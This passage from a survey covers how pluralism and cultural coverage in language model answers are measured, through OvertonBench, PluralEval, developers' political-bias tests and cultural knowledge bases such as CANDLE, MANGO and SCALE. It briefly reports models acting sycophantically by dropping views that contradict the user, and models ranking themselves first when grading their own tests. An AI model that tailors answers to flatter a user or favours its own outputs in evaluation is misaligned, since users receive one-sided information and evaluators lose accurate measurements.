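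The Gini index is especially misleading without a catalogue. Suppose a model names the same three philosophers in each of ten answers. If the evaluator includes only the philosophers the model named, each has ten mentions and the Gini index is 0, which looks like perfect equality. With a catalogue of 100 philosophers, the index is 0.97. Entropy is less affected because items that never appear add nothing to it, but for the same reason it doesn't show how many philosophers are missing.

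RADio needs even more information. Calibration requires a reading history, but a new conversation may contain only one question. Fragmentation requires the answers that other people received, which outside researchers usually have to simulate with invented users. Representation requires a set of available viewpoints to compare against, but for most questions nobody has compiled one.

The weights for rank are also hard to justify. They are based on the assumption that attention falls as people scroll down, but someone who gets three suggestions in a paragraph probably reads all three. Their order may be just an accident of phrasing, and a suggestion the model explains at length may matter more than the one it names first.

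## Measuring which human viewpoints an answer covers

To measure viewpoint coverage, an evaluator needs a list of the viewpoints people hold on a question and a test of whether an answer represents each one. In the OvertonBench benchmark, survey participants provide both. The list comes from their votes on each other's opinions, and the people who hold each viewpoint judge whether an answer represents it.

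### How OvertonBench finds viewpoints

For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited a sample of 1,208 Americans that matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the benchmark's 60 questions, 15 are political and come from Model Slant, an earlier study of political bias in models. The other 45 come from PRISM, a dataset of questions that people around the world put to models, and concern values and everyday life, such as "Do you believe in God?" and "Is piracy theft?"

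Each participant received three of the questions, so about 60 people dealt with each one. For every question, they did the following:

1. They wrote down their own view in up to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

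A program then grouped people who had voted alike, using a method from the online consultation platform Polis. It chose the number of groups separately for each question, so nobody had to decide in advance how many sides a debate has. A viewpoint counts as covered if the people in its group give the answer an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented".

viewpoint coverage = groups whose viewpoint the answer covers ÷ all groups

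The OvertonScore is a model's average viewpoint coverage over all the questions.

Participants approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Some difference was bound to appear because the program formed the groups from these same votes, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues take the difference as strong evidence that the groups hold different viewpoints. On a scale where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, the groups averaged 0.38.

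Many of the groups are also very small. The political questions averaged 9.6 groups, with about six people per group, and a question about firing government workers had 19 groups. Some of these "viewpoints" may mostly reflect the voting habits of one or two people.

### The carbon-emissions question

One of the political questions asks whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use it to illustrate the score, with three groups:

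| Viewpoint | People | Covered by o4-mini | Covered by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules are needed | 49 | yes | no |
| Regulate, but consider the economic effects | 3 | no | yes |
| Regulation is unnecessary | 8 | no | no |

OpenAI's o4-mini generated an argument that strict rules protect health and slow climate change, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick generated a recommendation for a balanced approach. Each answer covered one of three viewpoints, so both scored 0.33.

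A weighted version of the score counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it. By this measure, o4-mini scored 49/60, or 0.82, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 3/60, or 0.05. An answer that set out all three positions would score 1 on both versions if each group rated it at least 4.

The unweighted score is sensitive to very small groups. The paper's full results list four groups for climate policy, and the weighted scores are consistent with these being the same three groups plus a single person. Adding that person lowers o4-mini's unweighted score from 0.33 to 0.25, but its weighted score only from 0.82 to 0.80. In these results, o4-mini was the only model that satisfied the large group. Four models satisfied only the group of three, and the other three models satisfied nobody.

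### Scores for eight models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found OvertonScores from 0.350 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3, after adjusting for differences between questions. Only Gemma's score differed significantly from the average of 0.39. A model that always covered exactly one viewpoint would score 0.169.

The weighted scores averaged 0.48, below the 0.524 that a model would score by covering only the largest group on every question. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than that, at 0.530. Answers therefore often failed to satisfy even the largest group, so low viewpoint coverage doesn't always mean that a model sides with that group.

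Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if at least one of the eight answers covered it. The score rose to 0.69, or 0.77 with weights. On average, then, nearly a third of the groups were not satisfied with any of the eight answers.

It is unclear how close to 1 a real answer could get. Someone who wants strict carbon rules might rate an answer 3 if it describes their view fairly but gives equal space to their opponents. If most people rate answers this way, even an ideal summary of the debate would cover no one. The researchers tried thresholds between 3.6 and 4, and the top three models stayed the same, but they did not test whether participants would accept an answer written to include everyone.

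The ranking also depends heavily on the questions. The table gives each model's adjusted OvertonScore on the two question sets and its political slant in the Model Slant study. A slant of 0 is neutral, and negative values mean people thought the answers favoured Democratic views.

| Model | Political questions | Values and everyday life | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.396 | −0.120 |
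| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.433 | −0.068 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.289 | 0.433 | −0.080 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.282 | 0.368 | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.443 | −0.115 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.430 | −0.095 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.446 | −0.062 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.493 | not compared |

DeepSeek V3 came last on political questions and first on the others. o4-mini came first on political questions but second to last on the others, or last when viewpoints were weighted. o4-mini also came first in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' pilot study, which had 100 participants and covered only political questions. A developer who relied on the pilot to choose a model could have picked one of the weaker ones for questions about family or religion.

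### Viewpoint coverage and political neutrality

Across the seven models in both studies, the models that people considered more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (the correlation between neutrality and OvertonScore was −0.41). Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this is because a generic centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of the views people hold.

The explanation is plausible, but the correlation depends on one model. o4-mini has both the highest OvertonScore and the strongest slant, and the correlation among the other six models is close to zero. The table shows that neutrality and viewpoint coverage are different properties, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 had nearly the same slant but R1 covered noticeably more viewpoints. There is much less evidence that a developer would have to give up one to get the other.

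### Replacing the participants with a model

Evaluating each new model requires new human ratings, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them for the political questions. They gave it what a participant had written and that person's ratings of the other seven answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from using the average of those seven ratings as the prediction.

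The paper's main result for this judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. Each test behind that figure replaced one model's human ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven, so most of the ranking was correct from the start. When all eight predicted scores are ranked together, their rank correlation with the human scores is only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge would have ranked first and people ranked seventh.

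The researchers used the same judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188. The judge overrated Claude by 0.10, so the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 is too small to rank them, and Gemini's last place still needs confirmation from people.

### Viewpoints from online discussions

What people have already written online is a cheaper source of viewpoints. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes viewpoints from about 1,200 discussions in three Reddit forums: one on economics, one on politics, and one where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly.

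Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarises each group as a viewpoint. The researchers ask a model to list the opinions people might have about the situation, and a second model checks which of the crowd's viewpoints the list contains. Recall here is viewpoint coverage, and precision is the share of listed opinions that match one of the crowd's viewpoints.

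The main finding is that viewpoint coverage falls when the prompt reveals what the user believes. The models mostly dropped opinions that contradicted the user. The user's belief also affected the models' judgment of what other people think. In one test, Mundada and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which of two viewpoints had received more votes on the forum about personal conflicts. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% with a prompt that included a belief.

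A benchmark that pools answers across users can miss sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent every view across its users while repeating each user's view back to them. If half of a model's users favour a car ban and half oppose it, a sycophantic model will give both positions equally often, but no user will read the other side. OvertonBench avoids this problem by scoring each answer separately, but its questions don't include the user's opinion, so its scores may overstate how many viewpoints an answer covers when users mention their own.

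PluralEval's matching model agreed with human raters 80% of the time in a check of 100 pairs. In most of its errors, it was too lenient, such as when it accepted an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. The paper's reviewers also objected that nobody had tested whether people perceive high-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would need to know all the crowd's viewpoints to judge this. OvertonBench avoids this problem because each participant judges only the coverage of their own view.

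Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and its forums have their own political leanings, so the reference list doesn't represent any country's population. Asking for a list of ten opinions also makes it obvious that the user wants variety, so answers to ordinary questions could cover fewer viewpoints.

### DebateQA and PERSPECTRA

Other benchmarks start from written reference answers. *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,941 debatable questions, each with several partial answers that argue from different perspectives. A small language model scores a response by reading it and then computing how predictable each partial answer is. If the response has already made the case for a perspective, the matching partial answer should be more predictable. This method requires no yes-or-no decision about each viewpoint, but the score also depends on wording, so a response could score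 better by using phrases similar to the reference. A second score records whether the response acknowledges that the question is disputed. The 12 models tested were generally good at recognising a dispute but differed considerably in how many perspectives they presented.

*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise viewpoints in text that already contains them. It uses 762 short arguments for and against 100 controversial claims from the debate website Kialo. For each argument, the researchers found related Reddit comments and had GPT-4o write five longer versions in the style of a Reddit post, which gave 3,810 texts. Human raters scored the texts 4.92 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original argument. The models then had to count the distinct opinions in a mixed paragraph, match longer arguments to the original opinions, and decide which side a set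 of mixed arguments favours overall.

The models tended to count too many viewpoints. They also misread concessions, where a writer grants the other side a point before disagreeing. In one text in the dataset, the writer admits that Marvel is good at stories about teams and then argues that DC has the better characters. These errors matter for the other benchmarks because they often use a language model to judge how many viewpoints a discussion contains or whether an answer includes a particular viewpoint. If the judge counts a concession as support for the other side, a one-sided essay could get credit for two viewpoints.

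### The space of human responses

All these methods require someone to divide opinion into separate viewpoints. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* avoids that step. It uses embeddings to represent each human response as a point and draws a boundary around the points. One score is the share of a model's outputs that fall inside the boundary, and the other is how much of the human distribution those outputs cover.

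Models covered substantially less of the human distribution than other people's responses did. Most of the gap was at the edges, because the models' outputs clustered near the centre. In a test with Harry Potter fan fiction, models imitated a regular style that stayed close to the books more easily than the irregular forms particular to fan communities. Comparing models with other people is valuable because it gives a target that real writers have reached, unlike OvertonBench's maximum of 1.

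However, embeddings are a doubtful basis for such a map when questions are contested. They can place a claim next to its denial, so a model that argues only one side could seem to cover an area that contains both. An answer can also land at the edge of the map because its style is unusual, even if the opinion it expresses is common.

### Viewpoints lost in retrieval

A retrieval-augmented generation system can lose a viewpoint before the model writes anything, because the search may not return any passage that expresses it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 benchmarks for such systems. Only one tested whether a system could summarise a range of opinions. Two others tested whether the search finds different perspectives, and in one of those, the retrieved passages included every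 perspective in only 40% of cases.

Standard methods for making search results more varied don't ensure that the results cover different viewpoints. They usually drop passages whose embeddings are close to those of passages already selected, so they may drop a post opposing a fee because they have already selected one supporting it.

Agrawal and colleagues instead had a language model label the opinions in each document before indexing it. If a post on a sellers' forum praises the shipping and complains about the fees, it becomes two entries, each with its own sentiment and intensity. They tested this on posts from about 8,000 online sellers and on reviews of three hotels. The spread of sentiment in the retrieved passages was 18% closer to that of the whole collection for the forum, and up to 48% closer for the hotels. In 48 blind comparisons on the forum data, human evaluators preferred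 the resulting answers 79.2% of the time.

But the forum posts retrieved with the opinion labels came from a narrower range of sellers, covering 68.1% of their revenue bands, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary index. Sentiment is also a poor substitute for viewpoint. Two sellers can be equally angry about a fee, one because it's too high and the other because large competitors don't have to pay it. And the target is the mix of sentiment in the collection, so if mostly angry sellers post on the forum, a set of retrieved posts with a perfect score will be mostly angry too.

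Better search results are not enough if the model uses few of them. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) found that more varied passages did not by themselves make answers more varied. This is compatible with the finding by Wright and colleagues that models make more varied claims with retrieval than from memory, because adding sources can help even if making those sources more varied brings no further gain.

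In DIVERGE, a model answers a question, lists the viewpoints it has already used and proposes a new one. It then writes a search query for the new viewpoint, retrieves passages from the web and writes another answer from them. The program stores earlier viewpoints and passages to keep later rounds from repeating them. On questions from *Artificial Hivemind* and *IssueBench*, this roughly doubled diversity compared with asking the model directly, with little loss of quality as judged by a language model.

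DIVERGE's scores measure how much the answers differ from one another, and nobody checked them against viewpoints that people hold. The model proposes each new viewpoint itself, so some may have no supporters. The viewpoints are also spread across several answers, so a user would have to read them all, or read a summary, to benefit.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Developers have mostly tested whether their models treat political sides alike. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it wanted the model to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". It also reported that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. On OvertonBench, however, Llama 3.3 scored slightly higher than Llama 4 on both sets of questions. The differences are too small to show that Meta's changes reduced viewpoint coverage, but there is no sign that the changes improved it.

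OpenAI published its test in October 2025 as *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wordings that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's charged language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are relevant
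- refusing to answer without good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors and that bias appeared mostly in response to emotionally charged questions. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which isn't about politics, so it is weak evidence of how often political answers are biased.

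Anthropic followed in November 2025 with *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, which uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing sides, for example by asking for an essay in favour of the Democratic position on healthcare and one in favour of the Republican position. A grading model checks whether the two responses are equally helpful and well argued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic released the test so that other developers could use it.

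A model can score high on this test and still cover few viewpoints. Two equally persuasive one-sided essays count as even-handed, although each reader gets only one of them. Anthropic separately measured how often responses acknowledged opposing perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 28% of the time. That may be reasonable for a persuasive essay, since the user asked for one side, but it would be a more serious fault in an answer to someone trying to make up their mind.

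Both tests focus on American politics. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still leave out positions that neither party holds. OvertonBench can detect these omissions if enough participants hold those positions. Both companies also used their own models as graders, and a grader may miss biases it shares with the tested model.

### False balance

The most serious objection to all these measures is that some viewpoints don't deserve coverage. An answer that presents a baseless claim as one side of an open debate misleads the reader, yet it may score higher than an answer that leaves the claim out.

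Overton pluralism covers only reasonable viewpoints, but in practice whoever takes part in the benchmarks decides which ones those are. OvertonBench treats every group of participants as part of the range of reasonable opinion, without separately checking the evidence. This does little harm for a question about parenting styles, but one of its PRISM questions is about which conspiracy theory is likely to be true, and a well-informed answer to that should not try to satisfy every group. PluralEval likewise accepts any viewpoint that enough Reddit users have expressed.

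Evaluators can respond by giving viewpoints different weights:

weighted viewpoint coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the answer covers viewpoint i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose 80% of people believe vaccines do not cause autism, 15% are unsure and 5% believe they do. Suppose also that an answer explaining why the evidence rules out a link satisfies only the first group, while an answer presenting the matter as unresolved satisfies all three.

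| Weights | Answer that rejects the link | Answer that treats it as open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 1 |
| By number of people | 0.80 | 1 |
| By evidence, with all weight on "no link" | 1 | 1 |

Weighting reduces the penalty for leaving out an unfounded view, but it cannot make the misleading answer score lower than the accurate one, because these scores only penalise omissions. To penalise false balance, an evaluator also needs a measure of precision, such as the share of viewpoints presented as credible that are actually credible. The accurate answer would then score 1 and the misleading one 1/3. PluralEval computes precision, but against the crowd's opinions, so a popular falsehood would still count as correct.

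Weights based on popularity also let an answer score well while ignoring minority views. In the carbon example, an answer that ignored both smaller groups would still score 0.82, even though the group of eight is more than a tenth of the participants. Popularity doesn't show that a view is true, either. If half of a population came to believe that vaccines are linked to autism, an answer that rejected this belief would lose half its score.

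Weights based on evidence work for the vaccine question because it is factual. On carbon emissions, evidence can establish how much warming a policy would prevent, but not how much economic growth people should give up for it. An evaluator could split an answer about emissions into claims, check the factual ones against evidence, and measure viewpoint coverage only for the value judgments. Someone would still have to decide which claims are factual, and people on opposite sides of a debate often disagree about that.

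An answer that states how much support each view has, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, would inform the reader well but might not get a high score on OvertonBench. People who believe that vaccines cause autism would probably give a low rating to an answer that mentions their view only to explain why it's wrong. Training a model to raise its OvertonScore could therefore make it describe fringe views more sympathetically than the evidence justifies.

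Which views count as reasonable also depends on the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* reviewed work published up to mid-October 2026 and found four studies that assessed Overton pluralism against a defined human population. None of them compared countries or subgroups. OvertonBench's viewpoints on free speech and gun control come entirely from Americans, so an answer that covers all these viewpoints might still omit positions common elsewhere.

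## How cultural knowledge bases are built and what they leave out

To measure cultural coverage, an evaluator needs a list of what belongs to a culture, such as its dishes, clothes, festivals and customs. Researchers usually take this list from a cultural knowledge base, a structured collection of entities or assertions linked to countries, religions or other groups. They call it a knowledge graph if the entries are also linked to one another. Models lose points only for omitting things on the list, so a custom missing from the knowledge base doesn't affect any model's score.

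### Entities and assertions

Some knowledge bases consist of entities with properties. The largest open one is Wikidata, which volunteers maintain as a store of facts for Wikipedia and its sister projects. As Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025) describe in *Filling in the Blanks?*, a Wikidata item has an identifier; a name, description and alternative names in each language for which someone has written them; and statements that each pair a property with a value. An item for the flatbread lavash, for example, could have the statement "country of origin: Armenia". Editors can add references to a statement, and qualifiers that give context, such as the role an actor played in a film.

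Other knowledge bases consist of assertions about what a group does or believes, such as "tipping; Japan; Not a common practice" in MANGO, a collection described below. Entities are easier to count and to find in a model's answer because a program can search for their names. Assertions can include how people use a thing and what it means to them, but a program has to compare meanings to find them in an answer, and many assertions are true of only part of the group.

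### CANDLE: extraction from web pages

In *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) built CANDLE from a cleaned collection of 365 million English-language web pages. CANDLE covers 272 places, 14 religions and 100 occupations, and contains 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters. The table shows how much text was left after each step for one topic, the food of 196 countries.

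| Step | Text left |
|---|---|
| Start | 8 billion sentences |
| Find sentences that mention a country or its people | 300 million sentences |
| Keep general statements | 13 million sentences |
| Keep statements about food | 769,000 sentences |
| Group similar sentences | 42,000 clusters |
| Score and filter the clusters | 8,800 clusters |

One of the paper's examples is "Fried Rice is a popular Chinese dish". The program handles such a sentence as follows:

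1. It recognises "Chinese" as a reference to China.
2. It applies hand-written rules that remove personal experiences and single events. "I visited Germany to eat currywurst" fails, but the sentence about fried rice passes.
3. A language model estimates the probability that the sentence implies "This text is about food". This must be at least 0.5, and the probability for unrelated topics, such as politics or business, must be no more than 0.3.
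4. The program groups the sentence with similar ones about Chinese food, such as "Fried Rice is a famous dish from China". GPT-3 then writes one sentence to represent the cluster.
5. The cluster receives a score for how interesting it is.

The score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (frequency + distinctiveness + specificity + relevance) ÷ 4

Frequency is the size of the cluster compared with the others on Chinese food. Specificity is the share of nouns in the representative sentence, and relevance is the average probability from step 3. For distinctiveness, the program hides the country names and finds similar clusters from all countries. It divides the number of sentences in all food clusters by the number in the similar ones, takes the logarithm and rescales the result. If 7,000 of 700,000 sentences are in clusters about fried rice, the ratio is 100. For a dish with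 70 sentences, the ratio is 10,000, and its logarithm is twice as high.

This pushes down empty statements such as "Chinese food is good", but also practices that many countries share. The program then keeps at most 500 clusters per country and topic and drops those that come from too few websites, so it loses a local custom described on a single site, however good the description is. The entries also have no date field, so nothing marks customs that people have given up.

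Crowd workers rated 85% of a sample of assertions as plausible or ambiguous. On a scale from 0 to 2, ratings averaged 1.52 for assertions about places, but 1.25 for a sample spread evenly over five topics for the 196 countries. The raters agreed only moderately with one another.

These ratings don't show what CANDLE leaves out. It can include what English-language websites have published about Ethiopia, but nothing that Ethiopians have written in Amharic. The only places it covers below the national level are US states, so Tamil Nadu cannot have its own entries.

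### MANGO: distillation from a language model

The same research group later used a language model as the source. To build MANGO, described in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 with either a concept, such as chopsticks, or a culture, such as Japan. They asked for assertions that contrast cultures and included examples, such as rice being a staple in East Asia and a side dish in Europe. They took the first concepts and cultures from CANDLE and an older knowledge base, then used new ones from the model's answers in further prompts.

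Filtering left 507,780 assertions, which a program grouped into 167,396 clusters. In one cluster, the model condensed several statements about tipping in Japan into one sentence that describes the practice as unusual and possibly rude. Using the model cost $112.

Crowd workers rated MANGO's assertions slightly higher than CANDLE's for cultural relevance (1.53 versus 1.42 out of 2) and for avoiding stereotypes. But about a fifth of the raters said they were unfamiliar with the cultures they were judging, and Nguyen and colleagues note that most workers on the platform come from the United States or India. In a test of 100 conversations between people from different cultures, raters preferred replies written with MANGO's assertions as often as replies written with CANDLE's, although MANGO is almost three times as large.

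MANGO's 30,000 concepts and 11,000 cultures suggest wide coverage, but the entries are very unevenly spread:

| Culture | Assertions |
|---|---|
| United States | 9,097 |
| "Western countries" | 5,788 |
| Japan | 4,597 |
| India | 3,670 |
| "Amazonian tribes" | 143 |
| Hinduism | 106 |
| Maori culture | 73 |

The United States may have so many entries partly because the model usually contrasted other countries with it. The figure of 11,000 counts overlapping names, such as "East Asia" and "East Asian cultures", as separate cultures. Grouping similar names produced 1,610 clusters.

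Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5's training data is undocumented, so they cannot tell whether it has systematic gaps. They also cannot trace an assertion to its source, whereas CANDLE's sentences come from known web pages.

### If-then chains in several languages

CANDLE and MANGO consist of separate statements, but many customs are sequences of steps. An Indonesian wedding, for example, begins with a proposal and continues through several stages. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore built the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph from chains of actions. Each link records what someone needs to do before an action, what they or others are likely to do next, or what effect the action has.

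GPT-4o wrote the first links in chains of actions for 65 subjects, from breakfast to inheritance, in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. In three further rounds, it added steps between the actions and extended the chains. The researchers repeated this process in English and in each country's main language, producing 37,363 assertions in English and 16,709 in the other languages.

Two native speakers per country judged samples of the results. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of positive judgments, first for the English version and then for the native-language version.

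| Country | Specific to the country | Correct | Chain is coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80.8 / 59.1 | 86.9 / 85.2 | 70.2 / 59.9 |
| Egypt | 56.9 / 13.4 | 89.2 / 82.8 | 96.1 / 89.9 |
| Japan | 72.7 / 55.9 | 88.3 / 83.4 | 42.9 / 63.9 |
| Indonesia | 40.0 / 42.1 | 81.0 / 70.7 | 72.2 / 73.9 |
| England | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |

Most assertions were correct, but many would also have been correct for other countries. Only 13.4% of the Arabic assertions were specific to Egypt. This may be partly because the researchers used Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety shared by many countries. The coherence scores are harder to compare because the chains differed in length. For Japan, the English chains averaged 18 steps and the Japanese ones 4, so the English chains had many more steps where an error could occur.

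Tonga and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses cultural knowledge best in English. But when they added its assertions to the prompts of a dozen mostly small models, the native-language versions helped slightly more than the English ones. On multiple-choice questions about Arab culture, Arabic assertions raised average accuracy by 0.4 points, while English ones lowered it by 0.7 points. The English text may therefore read better without containing more of the local knowledge the questions require.

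Tonga and colleagues chose the five countries in the graph partly because they could find evaluators there. All five are well represented online, so the graph doesn't show how well the method would work for a country that GPT-4o has seen little text about.

### SCALE: three sources combined

*Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a collection of named items such as kimono for Japan and lavash for Armenia. SCALE combines three sources and covers 29 countries and 20 languages.

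The knowledge base started with Wikidata. To find dishes, a program followed properties such as "instance of" to classes such as "dish" and "native cuisine". For festivals, it collected items that editors had classed as a holiday, public holiday or federal holiday, so it would miss a village festival classed as something else.

Next, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the items already found for a country and category, and asked for 30 more. They repeated this ten times, which gave up to 300 candidates for, say, German clothing. They ranked the candidates by how often each appeared in web searches and, expecting the most errors in the bottom 30%, had people check only those. Three people from the country judged each of these items, and one "yes" was enough to keep it.

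This rule keeps regional items that most people in a country have never heard of, but it also lets in errors. If each judge wrongly approves a false item 10% of the time, and the judges err independently, 27% of false items will pass. Nobody checked the more popular 70% of candidates, and Stepanyan and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the collection.

Finally, they asked people in nine countries, including Ghana, India and Indonesia, to contribute food, clothing and festivals. This added about 200 items per category that the other methods had missed, even though Gemini had already generated up to 300 items for each country and category. A long list from a model can therefore still leave out many things that local people know. The other 20 countries, including Ethiopia, Peru and Armenia, had no such contributions.

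### Gaps in Wikidata

Volunteers add what interests them, and Ripoll and colleagues report that few Wikidata editors work across the whole site, so a country with few editors will tend to have fewer and less detailed entries. Coverage also varies by subject. Landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of SCALE's data, while Stepanyan and colleagues found little documentation of food and clothing.

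The most recent figures on geographic imbalance come from entries about people. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined 6.5 million of these entries, downloaded in August 2026. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of citizenship statements but have 14% of the world's population. The comparison is rough because Wikidata includes people from earlier centuries, and only 38% of the entries state a citizenship.

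Kronk also found that only 2.48% of the birthplaces that could be classified were rural, compared with 27.4% of the world's population. This probably overstates the gap, because the program could not classify the birthplaces named in another 508,270 entries, often for lack of coordinates. If all of these were rural, the share would rise to 24%. The finding that only 1.2% of entries state an ethnic group is more reliable, so evaluators cannot use Wikidata's own data to check how well it covers most minorities.

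Names are missing in many languages too. All the people in the dataset had an English label, but only 18.2% had a Hindi label and 5.1% a Swahili one. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) found that fewer than 15% of rarely viewed entities had names in Japanese or Chinese. An evaluator who searches a model's Hindi answers for the names in Wikidata will miss correct items unless someone translates the names first.

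Editors can fill these gaps if written sources exist, but they have more difficulty with customs that people pass on by word of mouth. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) recommends asking communities directly for this "offline" knowledge and combining it with Wikidata and material from models.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

SCALE and the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph sort their entries by country, which is common in this field. According to *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on the cultural abilities of language systems, 72.8% of papers use language as the main stand-in for culture and 22.2% use a country or region. Of the 57 papers reviewed in *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), 28% acknowledged that their stand-in was too coarse to capture differences within a group.

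Countries are convenient units because their names are easy to find in text and population figures exist for comparison. But *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) argues that states are political creations, shaped by colonisation and migration, and that their borders don't enclose uniform cultures. SCALE, for example, assigns one main language to each country, such as Hindi for India and English for Nigeria. Its builders say this misses the linguistic diversity of such countries.

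Practices that cross borders cause a different problem. People in Armenia, Iran, Turkey and Azerbaijan all bake lavash. If a knowledge base lists it only under Armenia, an answer about Iranian food gets no credit for mentioning it. Editors can enter several countries for one item in Wikidata, but someone has to do so for every shared dish. Emigrants and their descendants are also hard to place, since they may keep customs that have changed in the country their families left.

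Using smaller groups helps only if there is enough material about them. MANGO has entries for "Amazonian tribes", but this label combines many peoples with different languages and customs. Data is thin even for whole countries. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of language datasets, found no datasets explicitly linked to 39 of 197 countries, and ten or fewer for 121. It covers only one research community's datasets, so other material may exist.

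### The circularity problem

MANGO and the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph were used by their builders mainly to add cultural knowledge to prompts. Using such a knowledge base to score models instead can hide the gaps in cultural coverage that evaluators are looking for.

Suppose people in a region know 100 dishes and a model can name 60 of them. A knowledge base built from that model contains only those 60, so the model scores 100% on cultural coverage, though it would score 60% against the full list. A second model that also knows 60 dishes, but only 36 of those in the knowledge base, scores 36/60, or 60%. If both models learned from similar web pages, they may also omit many of the same dishes, and comparing the models would not reveal those shared omissions.

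Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, came close to testing this directly. Native speakers and GPT-4 Turbo each wrote questions about daily life in Indonesian and in Sundanese, a regional language with 34 million speakers. Models scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions, which also had less cultural depth. GPT-4 Turbo worked from a list of topics that people had compiled, so the experiment doesn't show which topics the model would have left out without the list. When the researchers had it adapt English questions to Indonesia, the Komodo dragon was overrepresented among the new topics.

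Models can also gain an advantage on tests they write themselves. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation and grade the results. Each model ranked itself first when results were averaged over four languages. The effect was strongest in languages with little training data, where each model reused its own narrow set of patterns. Part of the advantage came from the grading, and that part would not arise if a program looked for items from a knowledge base instead. However, *Silencer* (2025) found that some models were mostly at a disadvantage on model-written tests.

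Building the knowledge base with a different model from the one being tested removes the tested model's direct advantage, but the knowledge base can still leave out items that both models miss. Stepanyan and colleagues used SCALE to compare GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successor to the model that had generated part of SCALE, and neither did consistently better. This is some evidence against a strong advantage for Gemini, but both models could still be missing the same items.

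Human validation can remove false entries from a model's list, but it doesn't add what the model left out. Adding those items takes community sourcing, which means asking people what they know before showing them the list. Their answers could also help estimate how complete a knowledge base is. If local people name 50 festivals and the base contains 30 of them, it covers 60% of what they named. None of the four projects reports such a figure. SCALE comes closest, with roughly 200 new items per category, but it doesn't report the total number that people contributed, so readers can't calculate what share was missing.

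## Scoring model outputs against cultural knowledge bases

A program scores a model against a cultural knowledge base by searching the model's answers for the base's entries and counting the matches. Changing how the program recognises an entry, or what it divides the count by, can reverse a ranking of models even if the knowledge base stays the same.

### From a short text to a Wikidata entry

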